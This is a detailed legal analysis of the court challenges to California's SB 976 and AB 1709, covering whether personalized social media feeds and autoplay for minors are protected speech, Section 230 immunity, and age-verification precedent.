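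The panel disagreed with Davila about the rule that hides like counts from minors by default. Davila had doubted that a like count is speech. Nelson pointed out that a platform could show a minor a post and presumably tell her that other people had reacted to it, but not how many. The rule therefore depended on what the platform's message said, which made it content-based. It failed strict scrutiny because the state could instead encourage voluntary filters or teach families about them. The panel ordered Davila to block the rule.

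The default that makes minors' accounts private survived. It applies whatever the minor posts about, so the panel used intermediate scrutiny. Nelson thought it reasonable to expect that minors who can't seek the approval of a worldwide audience will spend less time online. Davila had upheld the default because it makes it harder for adults to exploit children.

### The companies' own lawsuits

The Ninth Circuit had in effect told the platforms to bring their own challenges. Google, Meta and TikTok each did so in November 2025, submitting sworn descriptions of their systems. They challenged only the feed rules: the parental consent requirement, the default limit of one hour a day, and the setting that lets a parent choose a non-personalized opening feed. On August 5, 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block any of these rules.

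The companies' main argument has four premises:

1. Compiling other people's speech is expressive.
2. Ranking posts for a user is a way of compiling them, and it conveys a message to that user.
3. People at the companies design the ranking and set its goals.
4. Nobody can separate personalization from content moderation, which *Moody* protects.

If all four are true, a rule against personalized ranking restricts the companies' own speech, and California has to justify the rule. Davila held that the companies had not shown that their feeds are expressive, so he did not have to decide whether the evidence of harm could justify the rules.

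### Compiling other people's speech

The first premise has strong support. The Supreme Court has protected the choices of newspaper editors and parade organizers, and a cable operator's choice of channels. In *Moody* it described selecting and organizing other people's speech for a compilation as expressive activity in its own right.

Davila thinks the companies read too much into that passage. In 2024 he cited two cases that *Moody* discusses. In those cases, a shopping mall had no First Amendment right to exclude people handing out pamphlets, and law schools had no such right to exclude military recruiters, because neither expressed anything by acting as host. He concluded that a limit on compiling speech raises a First Amendment problem only if it impairs the compiler's own expression.

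In 2026 he added that the newspaper and parade cases involved laws that forced someone to carry an unwanted message. Florida, for instance, had required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had attacked. SB 976 doesn't force a platform to carry any post or stop it from removing one.

The mall and the law schools are weak comparisons, however. Choosing and ordering videos is most of what TikTok does for its users, whereas shoppers don't visit a mall to see pamphleteers in a chosen order. A law can also interfere with editing without forcing a newspaper to add anything. If a state made newspapers print articles in the order reporters filed them, readers could still find every article, but editors could no longer choose what goes on the front page.

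This objection helps the companies, but they still need to show that a personalized ranking expresses some view, because an editor who designs a front page has formed a view of the articles.

### Whether the ranking conveys a message

TikTok told the court that its feed conveys that a video fits the company's values and that the company thinks the user will find it informative or entertaining. YouTube said its feed conveys that the user will probably find the videos interesting and enriching. Meta said it wants users to understand that its services reflect their interests and preferences.

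Davila answered that such a feed is "merely a mirror" that shows users their own interests. He described the companies' message as a template: we are showing you *blank* because we think you will find it interesting. He reasoned that editorial judgment lies in filling in the blank, which the company leaves to a predictive model. But when the company moderates content, people at the company fill in the blank, for example by deciding that they don't want nudity on the platform.

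His example was cat videos. A platform shows someone a series of them because the user has finished similar videos before or tends to watch videos of that length, not because its executives think cats are good animals. The executives may have no opinion about cats. If they promoted cats to everyone, some users would enjoy the service less, which would defeat the purpose of personalizing it.

The example shows that the company isn't praising cats, but the companies didn't claim that it was. They claim to be conveying a judgment about the user, as a bookseller does when she tells a regular customer that he would love a new romance novel. Her recommendation is speech because it conveys a judgment about the customer, even if she dislikes romance novels and expresses no view of this one's merits.

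Davila's earlier reasoning gives the companies some support. In 2024 he wrote that if people design an algorithm to recommend interesting posts, the feed "probably does reflect a message" that users are likely to find those posts interesting. He had doubts about algorithms with another purpose, such as maximizing time spent on the app. Such an algorithm promotes posts its makers disagree with as readily as posts they like, so it is hard to regard the result as their message. In 2026 the companies presented almost exactly the message he had described, and he held that it wasn't expressive.

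The two orders do not directly contradict each other. The 2024 remark was about a hypothetical algorithm, while in 2026 Davila had the companies' descriptions of how their systems predict what will keep users engaged. But in the 2026 order Davila never explains why a message that "probably" existed in the hypothetical case is missing in the real one, and the companies can fairly ask an appeals court for that explanation.

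California can answer the bookseller comparison better than it can answer the 2024 passage. The bookseller tells the customer something, whereas a feed usually plays the next video and leaves the user to infer why. Davila warned in 2024 that a viewer's inference can't be enough to make an action speech, because a good lawyer could attach a meaning to almost any action. The bookseller also chose the novel herself, whereas no TikTok employee chose Ana's next video.

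### Whether engineers' choices make the feed expressive

The third premise is the companies' answer to that last point. The companies argue that people wrote the algorithms and chose what they should predict and optimize for, so a company speaks through the software it instructs.

Davila accepted that people are involved at many stages, but he held that their involvement can't make a message expressive if it wasn't already. He also didn't think that a decision to maximize engagement expresses anything by itself. He agreed with the state that the feeds act as "dumb pipes", a phrase he took from Alito's opinion in *Moody*. Alito had taken it from a dissent by Justice Antonin Scalia.

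That phrase is hard to reconcile with the rest of the order. A pipe delivers whatever enters it, while YouTube's system picks a few videos for each person from an enormous pool. Automation alone can't be the problem, because Davila treats platforms' use of software to find posts that break their rules as expressive. His reasoning depends on the difference between moderation rules, which are about the posts, and personalization, which is about the user.

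The engineers' choices don't always fit on one side of that line. Suppose a platform counts a comment as five likes because its managers believe discussion is worth more than silent watching. That is a judgment about what sort of conversation the service should encourage, and it changes what millions of people see. If they chose the same number because people who comment stay on the app longer, it looks much more like a business decision. The formula is the same in both cases, so a court would need emails and testimony to learn the managers' reason.

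This argument could succeed under Nelson's spectrum, which gives weight to human editorial directions. A court applying the spectrum could also rule against the companies if their directions amount to little more than keeping people watching. The outcome could differ between YouTube and TikTok.

Machine learning makes it harder to trace a feed back to anyone's judgment. In 2024, Davila gave the example of software that removes posts promoting self-harm. At first the software reflects the judgment of the people who labeled its training examples, but it does so less and less as it keeps learning from other data without supervision. Nelson called artificial intelligence "a doctrinal and factual question mark all its own" and did not address it further.

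### Whether moderation and personalization can be separated

Meta argued that there is "no material distinction" under the First Amendment between moderation algorithms and personalization algorithms. If the two are inseparable, a law against personalization also restricts the expressive choices that *Moody* protects.

Davila found that the companies' own descriptions separate content moderation from personalization, with moderation coming first. The two also differ in kind, because moderation carries what he called a moral valence. Meta's standards contain 23 policies, each with a stated rationale, and when Meta excludes hate speech, it shows people that it thinks hate speech is bad. It doesn't express an opinion of a video by predicting that a user will finish it.

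Platforms also moderate during ranking. They demote posts that they dislike but don't ban, and a demotion can enter the same score as the predictions. Suppose a platform halves the score of any video promoting a miracle cure. One such video would have scored 3.00 for Ben, but it now scores 1.50 and drops below the baking lesson at 2.10 and the skateboarding clip at 1.60. The resulting ranking reflects both the company's disapproval and the predictions about Ben, and nobody looking at his screen could tell their effects apart.

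However, an engineer could delete the predictions and keep the penalty. If the platform ranked videos by total views, it could count a cure video with 600,000 views as though it had 300,000. The company would still express its disapproval, and SB 976 would not restrict it. On this premise, Davila has the stronger argument, at least for platforms whose systems work this way.

Meta argued in a footnote to its motion that the Supreme Court's reservation in *Moody* about feeds that respond "solely" to users doesn't apply to Facebook, because Facebook's feed also enforces content standards. It noted that the feeds the Court discussed were Facebook's and YouTube's, which combine moderation with personalization.

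Davila replied that *Moody* dealt only with moderation and doesn't make a whole feed expressive just because the feed includes some moderation. His reading fits the facts of *Moody*, since the Florida and Texas laws targeted moderation. But the word "solely" in *Moody*'s reservation is a problem for California, because hardly any large platform runs a feed with no content standards. If the reservation covers only such feeds, it covers almost nothing that SB 976 regulates.

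In 2024 Davila had suggested a way around this problem. The First Amendment allows a law that restricts conduct other than speech to place incidental burdens on speech mixed up with that conduct. If a company can easily remove the user data and keep its moderation, a ban on using the data may burden only the part of the feed that isn't expressive. This reasoning works even if the feed as a whole contains some expression, so it may be a safer basis for upholding the law than the claim that the feed is a mirror.

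### Data, distribution and the right to receive posts

The companies also relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a 2011 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law. The law had barred drugmakers from using a doctor's prescribing records to market drugs to that doctor. The companies see SB 976 as a similar attempt to stop a speaker from using information about its audience.

Davila distinguished the two laws by how the data was used. Sales representatives were already speaking when they promoted a drug, and the records made their pitch more persuasive. A personalized feed, in his view, has no message of its own for the data to improve, because it could end up showing anything. This distinction depends on his holding that the feed isn't expressive. If an appeals court rejects that holding, *Sorrell* becomes one of the companies' best cases.

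Meta argued separately that SB 976 burdens its right to distribute speech that the First Amendment fully protects. Davila answered that a personalized compilation isn't fully protected speech. That may miss the point, since the individual posts are fully protected, and Meta has a First Amendment interest in distributing them, just as a bookshop has one in selling books it didn't write. The better answer is that SB 976 lets Meta distribute all of those posts to minors, as long as it doesn't use their data to choose among them.

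The companies also argued that SB 976 violates their users' right to receive information by keeping posts from teenagers. The Supreme Court relied on that right in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), when it held that Georgia couldn't punish a man for having obscene films at home.

One of Davila's answers was that *Stanley* concerned obscenity, which is not protected speech, while the main issue here is whether the companies are expressing anything. That distinction is weak, because if people have a right to receive even obscene films at home, it is hard to see why they should have less of a right to receive lawful videos about astronomy. The right also belongs to the viewer, so it shouldn't depend on whether the platform is speaking.

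His other answer, that SB 976 removes nothing and minors can still search for any post, is much stronger. The companies replied that with so many videos available, a search may not find what a user wants. They cited a 2000 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule that had led most cable operators to carry sexual channels only at night. Davila pointed out that viewers in that case could not get the programs for two-thirds of the day, whereas a minor can search at any hour.

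He had made the same point in 2024 with a comparison to libraries. A library holds more books than anyone could sort through, but a book doesn't become inaccessible because no librarian has recommended it. The comparison answers the claim about access, but it also points to effects that the claim leaves out. If a state barred librarians from recommending books to a 14-year-old based on what she had borrowed before, every book would still be on the shelf, but she would find fewer of the ones she wanted. Most people would also say the state had restricted the librarians' speech. Whether the same is true of a platform depends on whether it is enough like a librarian, which is the earlier question about expression.

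### What the state would have to prove if feeds were speech

SB 976 could still survive a ruling that feeds are expressive. Courts would then have to choose a level of scrutiny, and the rulings so far favor the state on this point. NetChoice argued that the law is content-based because it covers social media and exempts sites limited to sales and consumer reviews. Davila and the Ninth Circuit both disagreed. Davila gave the example of two travel blogs that can publish the same posts, though only one allows comments. Nelson called the exemption for sales and reviews "a close question" but found it content-neutral.

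The feed rules would therefore probably face intermediate scrutiny. The Supreme Court earlier held that cable television operators are speakers when they choose channels, but still upheld a law requiring them to carry local stations. California could hope for a similar result.

The state would need evidence, however. In 2024 Davila accepted its expert evidence that social media can harm minors, which included small experiments and large observational studies. He found that the state had an important interest, but he still ruled against the notification limits because they left out so many similar notifications. The companies could object to the feed rules on the same ground, since SB 976 doesn't apply when a studio ranks its own films for a 14-year-old using everything it knows about her. The state would have to show that feeds of users' posts do more harm than personalized rankings of a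 company's own content, and research rarely compares the two.

Strict scrutiny would be much harder to survive. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state had shown only that the games were correlated with harm. Most of the evidence about teenagers and personalized feeds is also correlational. *Brown* also rejected the idea that a state may generally keep children from hearing things without their parents' prior consent.

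### The appeal

The companies appealed and asked Davila to block the feed rules while the Ninth Circuit considered the case. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reported that he refused later in August because they had not shown that complying in the meantime would cause them irreparable harm. Courts treat even a brief loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable harm, but he had already ruled that the companies were unlikely to prove such a loss.

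On September 10, the day Newsom signed AB 1709, the three companies asked the federal appeals court to block enforcement, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision doesn't settle this appeal. The panel held only that some personalized feeds may be expressive and others not, depending on the facts. It had no evidence from TikTok, which isn't a NetChoice member, and it declined to rule on the feeds of Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Appeals judges normally defer to a trial judge's decision to refuse an injunction unless it rests on a legal error. The companies' best chance is therefore to show that Davila misread *Moody*, rather than to dispute how their software works.

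Even a loss on appeal wouldn't end the lawsuits, because Davila's ruling is only preliminary.

### What California can enforce

Courts have not reviewed the duty to determine users' ages because it doesn't start until January 1, 2027. In 2024 and 2025 both courts called NetChoice's challenge to this duty premature, because the Attorney General had not yet decided which methods would count. The burden on speech depends on the method, since a demand for photo identification could deter many adults, while a check that runs in the background might deter almost none. Davila added that the challenge could become ripe for review if the deadline approached without final rules.

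YouTube also argued in 2026 that the phrase "verified parent" is too vague. Davila consulted a legal dictionary and found it clear enough: a platform has to confirm that someone is the child's parent before letting that person change the settings.

After the rulings of August 2026, the main parts of the law stood as follows:

| Part of SB 976 | Can California enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parental consent for an addictive feed | Yes | Davila found no likely First Amendment violation, and the companies appealed |
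| One-hour daily limit on the feed, unless a parent changes it | Yes | Same ruling |
| Parent's choice of a non-personalized opening feed | Yes | Same ruling |
| Private accounts by default | Yes | The rule survived intermediate scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit |
| Hidden like counts by default | No, under the Ninth Circuit's instructions to Davila | The rule is content-based and failed strict scrutiny |
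| No notifications at night or during school hours without consent | No | The limits left out too many similar notifications, and the state didn't appeal |
| Parent's control over hours, with an overnight limit on access by default | No | Davila treated it as a duplicate of the notification limits |
| Yearly figures on minors and consent | No | The duty compels speech and failed strict scrutiny, and the state didn't appeal |
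| Age determination | From January 1, 2027 | Both courts found NetChoice's challenge premature |

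## The lawsuits against the 2026 law

Google, Meta and TikTok each sued Attorney General Rob Bonta over AB 1709 in federal court on November 4, 2026, eight weeks before the law was due to take effect. The Ninth Circuit had not yet decided whether Davila was right about SB 976. All three companies argue that AB 1709 violates the First Amendment and conflicts with Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what others post.

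The lawsuits repeat much of the case against SB 976. But AB 1709 has no exception for parental consent, bans autoplay by name, and in some cases requires platforms to delete accounts. Davila's August 2026 order covered none of these differences. It also dealt only with the First Amendment, so the Section 230 argument is new too.

### The three complaints

Each company asks for a declaration that parts of the law are unlawful as applied to its own services, and for an injunction against enforcing those parts. The Dispute Index lists the cases and what each company emphasizes:

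| | Google and YouTube | Meta | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal court | Northern District of California | Northern District of California | Central District of California |
| Case number | 5:26-cv-13204 | 3:26-cv-13201 | 2:26-cv-12965 |
| Length of complaint | 28 pages | 49 pages | 60 pages |
| Emphasis | Parents should choose | Platforms have editorial discretion | TikTok would have to redesign its service for younger users |

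Meta's suit covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads and has five counts, according to Rijo. One count challenges the ban on personalized feeds under the First Amendment, and another challenges the ban on autoplay on the same ground. The other three challenge those two bans and the account-deletion rule under Section 230. Meta wants the court to set aside four provisions for its services: the definitions of the two features, the definition of a covered platform, the ban and the deletion rule.

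Meta does not challenge the duty to check a user's age before providing an addictive feature, or the penalties. If a judge blocked only the ban on features, Meta would still have to check the ages of adults who use its feeds. If the judge also blocked the definition of a covered platform, AB 1709's age-check duty would no longer apply to any platform, but SB 976 would still require Meta to determine who is an adult.

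Google's claims differ slightly. According to The Dispute Index, Google challenges the limits on both feeds and autoplay under Section 230, but challenges only the limit on feeds under the First Amendment. Google cites its parental controls and the systems that steer younger viewers toward suitable videos. Its spokesman José Castañeda told the Associated Press that overly broad laws "actually break the systems we've built", Newsday reported.

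TikTok is clearly right about the redesign, since the For You feed is its main screen. The cost could help it get an injunction, because states are generally immune from damages suits in federal court, and TikTok couldn't recover the money if it complied in January and won a year later. But a company must also show that it is likely to win, and the cost of a redesign doesn't affect whether a feed counts as speech.

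### Where the cases go

Davila heard all three companies' cases over SB 976, but this time TikTok sued in Los Angeles. Its US headquarters are in nearby Culver City, which is an ordinary reason to sue there. The choice also puts its case before a judge who hasn't already rejected its argument. Davila sits in San Jose, but Meta asked for the San Francisco or Oakland division because its headquarters are in San Mateo County.

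Google filed in San Jose. Its case number ends in SVK, the initials of Susan van Keulen, a magistrate judge there. A magistrate judge can rule on an injunction request only if both sides consent, so the case may well move to a district judge. Either side can also ask the Northern District to treat the new cases as related to the SB 976 cases, which could send them to Davila.

No other trial judge has to follow Davila's order. A judge in Los Angeles could find that TikTok's For You feed is expressive while a judge in San Jose finds that YouTube's feed isn't. TikTok would then be free, for a while, of rules that still bound YouTube. The Ninth Circuit hears appeals from both districts, and its eventual ruling in the SB 976 appeal will bind both.

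### Editorial choice, this time with autoplay

Davila has already considered the companies' main argument about feeds. AB 1709's definition of an addictive feed opens with the same words as the earlier law's. The new law changes which children the rule covers and whether a parent can consent, but not whether a ranking conveys a message. A judge who accepts that a personalized feed merely reflects its user will probably reject the new First Amendment claims about feeds too.

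The state hasn't answered the new complaints in detail. Bonta's office said on November 5 that it was reviewing them and committed to defending the state's laws. Its answer on feeds is likely to resemble what Choe, representing California, told Davila in the SB 976 cases. According to Courthouse News' *Tech companies ask to block California law restricting personalized feeds for minors*, Choe described the algorithm as number crunching on millions of data points, with no human deciding what to recommend.

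Meta has changed its wording slightly since its complaint against SB 976, Meta (2025), in which it objected that the state was restricting it from "curating and disseminating" compilations to teenagers. In the new complaint, Meta contends that the state "compels" it to present posts in the way the state prefers, as Bot Mutiny's *Meta Sues California Attorney General Bonta Over AB 1709 Ban* (2026) reported. The change may be a response to Davila, who had distinguished the newspaper and parade cases because the laws in those cases forced someone to carry an unwanted message. The new wording does little for Meta's case, because AB 1709 doesn't make Instagram carry any post or put any particular one first.

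TikTok compares itself to bookstores, television networks and streaming services, which it says also choose material based on their customers' preferences. The comparison with a network mostly helps California, because a network studies its audience and then broadcasts one schedule to everybody, which AB 1709 still allows TikTok to do for users under 16. Streaming is a better example for TikTok, because the law lets a studio rank its own films for a child using her whole viewing history.

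Davila's reasoning doesn't resolve the autoplay claim, because autoplay starts a video but doesn't select it. Meta can argue that the way a publisher presents material is part of the publisher's expression. For example, stopping a film every ten minutes until someone pressed a button would change the film.

Requiring a pause between two strangers' clips is different, though, because it leaves both clips intact. It is hard to say what Instagram expresses by starting a cooking video without a tap. Meta also says it will let minors and their parents turn autoplay off, which suggests it regards autoplay as a convenience. If a judge still treats autoplay as speech, the ban would probably face intermediate scrutiny because it is content-neutral. California would then need evidence that autoplay harms teenagers, but the best experiment so far measured how long adults watched Netflix.

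### The missing parental choice

In 2025, Google complained that SB 976 burdened minors' right to discover content without a parent's permission, according to Bloomberg Government. Now it complains that AB 1709 gives a parent's permission no effect. The two positions are consistent, since a ban is a heavier burden than a consent requirement, but the state's lawyers will surely cite the first against Google.

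If Davila is right that feeds aren't speech, the loss of parental consent makes little difference to the First Amendment claims. California would need only a rational reason for withholding the choice from parents, and the collective trap Haidt and Iyer describe is one. Parents might claim a constitutional right to direct their children's upbringing, but they aren't plaintiffs, and none of Meta's five counts relies on that right.

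The argument matters if a judge decides that feeds are speech, because the companies can then point to SB 976 as a milder rule California already has. The state would have to explain why consent isn't enough, without the yearly figures on consent that SB 976 was supposed to produce.

Meta can also cite the milder rules in its August settlement with California and other states, such as the two-hour daily limit. The company calls AB 1709 overinclusive because the bans apply regardless of how long a minor spends online. A minor who uses Instagram for ten minutes loses the same features as one who scrolls for five hours.

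California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office lists the settlement's non-personalized feed as an "option" for users under 18. Meta can therefore ask why an option Bonta accepted in August would be inadequate in January.

California can reasonably answer that the settlement was a compromise that binds only Meta, and that the legislature, which passed AB 1709 five days later, was free to ask for more. It also isn't clear that a time limit addresses the same harm, since the large *JAMA* study found that addictive use predicted suicidal behavior but total screen time didn't.

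The state can also point out that it doesn't let parents consent to everything. A 15-year-old in California can't get a tattoo even if her mother agrees, although the Ninth Circuit has held that tattooing is fully protected expression. Tattoos are permanent and involve needles, so the state has more concrete reasons for restricting them than for restricting feeds.

### The account-deletion rule

Meta told the Associated Press that AB 1709 would force it either to drop features that help suit its apps to teenagers' ages or to separate thousands of young Californians from "family, friends, and their communities."

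Deleting accounts weakens an argument that worked well for the state in the SB 976 cases, where Davila stressed that minors could still find any post by searching. A 14-year-old without an account can't post, comment or write to her friends. In 2017 the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that kept registered sex offenders off social media, partly because so much speech now takes place there. A 14-year-old with no criminal record arguably has at least as strong a claim to an account.

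But AB 1709 doesn't require her to leave. Meta decides whether to offer her an account without the two features. If the state can lawfully ban those features, it is hard to blame the state when Meta deletes her account instead. If it can't, Meta wins its challenge to the feature bans and doesn't need a separate claim about deletion. That may be why Meta challenges the deletion rule only under Section 230.

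### Section 230

Under the Ninth Circuit's long-standing three-part test, Section 230 protects a defendant if it runs an online service, the state-law claim would treat it as a publisher or speaker, and the material came from someone else. Instagram is an online service that shows other people's posts, so the argument will be about the second part, whether a ban on personalized ranking treats Meta as a publisher.

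Meta argues that Section 230 applies because sorting and arranging other people's material is part of publishing. It cites Ninth Circuit decisions including *Doe 1 v. Twitter* (2025), a suit over child sexual abuse material in which the court allowed some claims and held that Section 230 barred others. A 2019 Ninth Circuit decision also helps Meta. A man had died after buying heroin laced with fentanyl from a dealer he met on a website that recommended discussion groups to its users. The court threw out his mother's suit and treated the recommendations as part of publishing.

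Meta also has helpful precedent in the Northern District. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal lawsuits over teenage social media addiction, held in 2023 that Section 230 barred claims about algorithms that promote addictive engagement, but she allowed claims about missing parental controls and weak age checks. Meta appealed in that litigation. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit said it had no jurisdiction at that stage, because Section 230 can be a defense to liability but doesn't give immunity from being sued. The Ninth Circuit's ruling doesn't settle whether a state can forbid a kind of feed.

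California will probably begin its reply with two other Ninth Circuit cases. In 2021 the court let parents whose sons had died in a high-speed crash sue Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed. It allowed the suit because the claim concerned the app's design, not anything a user had posted. In 2019 the court upheld a Santa Monica ordinance that stopped home-rental sites from processing bookings for unlicensed properties. The sites could comply without reviewing the content of the listings.

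AB 1709 resembles the Santa Monica ordinance in that respect. Meta can obey it without reading a single post, and the law doesn't penalize it for showing a false or dangerous video. EPIC (2026), which supported the state in the SB 976 cases, describes the decision to add engagement-maximizing features as "content-agnostic", which should help California. But Snap made the speed filter itself, and Santa Monica regulated bookings. AB 1709 regulates the order in which a company displays other people's posts, which is much closer to publishing than either.

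California will have to be careful about which harms it stresses. Choe told Davila about a girl who lost consciousness after choking herself, following recommended videos of the "blackout challenge", in which people film themselves being asphyxiated. That example is risky for the state to use because the danger lay in what other users' videos showed. Choe's other argument, that personalization reduces teenagers' sleep and their attention at school whatever they watch, is less vivid but fits Section 230 better.

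The Third Circuit, an appeals court in Philadelphia, addressed the same issue in 2024. A ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok recommended a blackout video to her, and her mother sued. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not bar claims based on it. The companies risk the same ruling when they argue that their feeds are speech.

Davila's order creates the opposite problem for California. He accepted that a feed is only a "dumb pipe" for other people's posts. If so, punishing a company for its feed looks a lot like punishing it for distributing those posts, which Section 230 prevents. California would have to persuade a judge that ranking posts can be the company's own conduct without being its speech.

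The other two Section 230 counts challenge the autoplay ban and the deletion rule. The autoplay ban is easier for California to defend than the feed ban because it covers a studio's own films as well as users' clips, so the duty doesn't depend on a company's role as the publisher of somebody else's material. The deletion rule is less vulnerable than it first looks, even though deleting an account usually takes down what its owner posted and deciding what to take down is a publisher's job. The duty depends on the user's age, not on her posts, and a platform can avoid it by offering the plainer account.

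The companies' chances seem better under Section 230 than under the First Amendment, at least before a judge inclined to follow Davila. If they win under Section 230, the court won't need to weigh evidence of harm or choose a level of scrutiny. Courts also generally prefer to decide a case under a statute when that lets them avoid a constitutional question. A win would also endanger SB 976, because its consent rule regulates the same ranking.

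### Age checks and *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

The remaining objection, which EFF and CCIA have pressed, is that AB 1709 makes adults prove their age to use features that are lawful for them. The Supreme Court's main recent decision on age verification is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025).

The Free Speech Coalition, a trade group for the adult entertainment industry, had challenged a Texas law that requires age checks on websites if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Court upheld the law by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that minors have no First Amendment right to see material that is obscene for them, so a state may require proof of age to keep it from them. Adults do have a right to see it, but in his view the check burdened that right only incidentally, so he applied intermediate scrutiny, which the law satisfied.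 Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, would have applied strict scrutiny because the law burdened adults' access to speech based on its content.

*Paxton* helps California against any claim that age checks for adults are inherently unconstitutional or always trigger strict scrutiny. But the majority based its reasoning on speech that minors have no right to receive. Most Instagram posts are lawful for a 14-year-old to see, and AB 1709 lets her search for them. If a court decides that a personalized feed is protected speech, California can't simply apply *Paxton*'s reasoning. The state would have little need for the case if the court decides that the feed isn't speech, because an adult who refuses the check would lose only features that the First Amendment doesn't protect.

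The *Paxton* decision may be limited. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let a Mississippi law that requires age checks and parental consent for minors' social media accounts generally stay in force while a challenge continued. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had joined the *Paxton* majority, wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional.

The two age checks also differ. An adult who refuses the Texas check can't use the website, but one who refuses the AB 1709 check can still search YouTube and watch the results. Many Californians' phones will send only an age bracket, whereas the Texas law relies on government ID or on records such as mortgage and employment data. However, AB 1709 affects nearly everyone who uses a large social media app, not only visitors to pornographic sites.

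In its brief on SB 976, EPIC argued that whether an age check is constitutional depends on the facts. That was a good reason for the courts to wait in 2024, but it will be weaker once platforms have to start checking ages.

### The position in early December, and January 1

Filing a complaint doesn't suspend a law. Meta lists a preliminary injunction among the remedies it requests, but Rijo found no separate motion or hearing date in the November 4 filing. The Northern District ordinarily requires 35 days' notice before a hearing on a motion, so a company that filed one after November 27 would need a faster schedule to be heard before the law takes effect. In 2024, Judge Davila ruled only seven weeks after NetChoice sued. A company can also ask for a temporary restraining order, which briefly blocks enforcement while a judge considers an injunction.

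On December 7, 2026, KQED's *AI Toy Ban, Age Gates* still said the new rules would start on January 1 unless the technology companies blocked them first.

The SB 976 appeal could also affect these lawsuits. MediaPost's *California Battles Google, Meta Over Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reported that California has urged the Ninth Circuit to reject the companies' request to block SB 976 during the appeal.

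Unless a court intervenes, covered platforms must stop giving users under 16 personalized feeds and autoplay on January 1. Suing doesn't excuse a company from complying. If Meta left the feed on through January without a court order and later lost, prosecutors could seek penalties for those weeks, and Meta would have difficulty claiming it hadn't known about the law.

Even a complete win against AB 1709 wouldn't take the companies back to the feeds they offer adults, because SB 976 would still apply. For Instagram, the possible combinations of court orders would have these effects on personalized feeds:

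| Court orders in force | 15-year-old on Instagram | 17-year-old on Instagram | 15-year-old on a covered app that didn't sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Forbidden | Needs a parent's consent | Forbidden |
| Injunction against AB 1709 for Meta | Needs a parent's consent | Needs a parent's consent | Forbidden |
| Injunction against SB 976's feed rules for Meta | Forbidden | No consent needed | Forbidden |
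| Both injunctions for Meta | No consent needed | No consent needed | Forbidden |

District attorneys can also enforce AB 1709, and an injunction might not stop them. Bonta is the only defendant in the three suits, and Meta asks the court to restrain him and his staff. The California constitution lets the Attorney General supervise district attorneys, so a judge might word an order to cover them. But if the order named only Bonta, a district attorney could argue that she was still free to sue.
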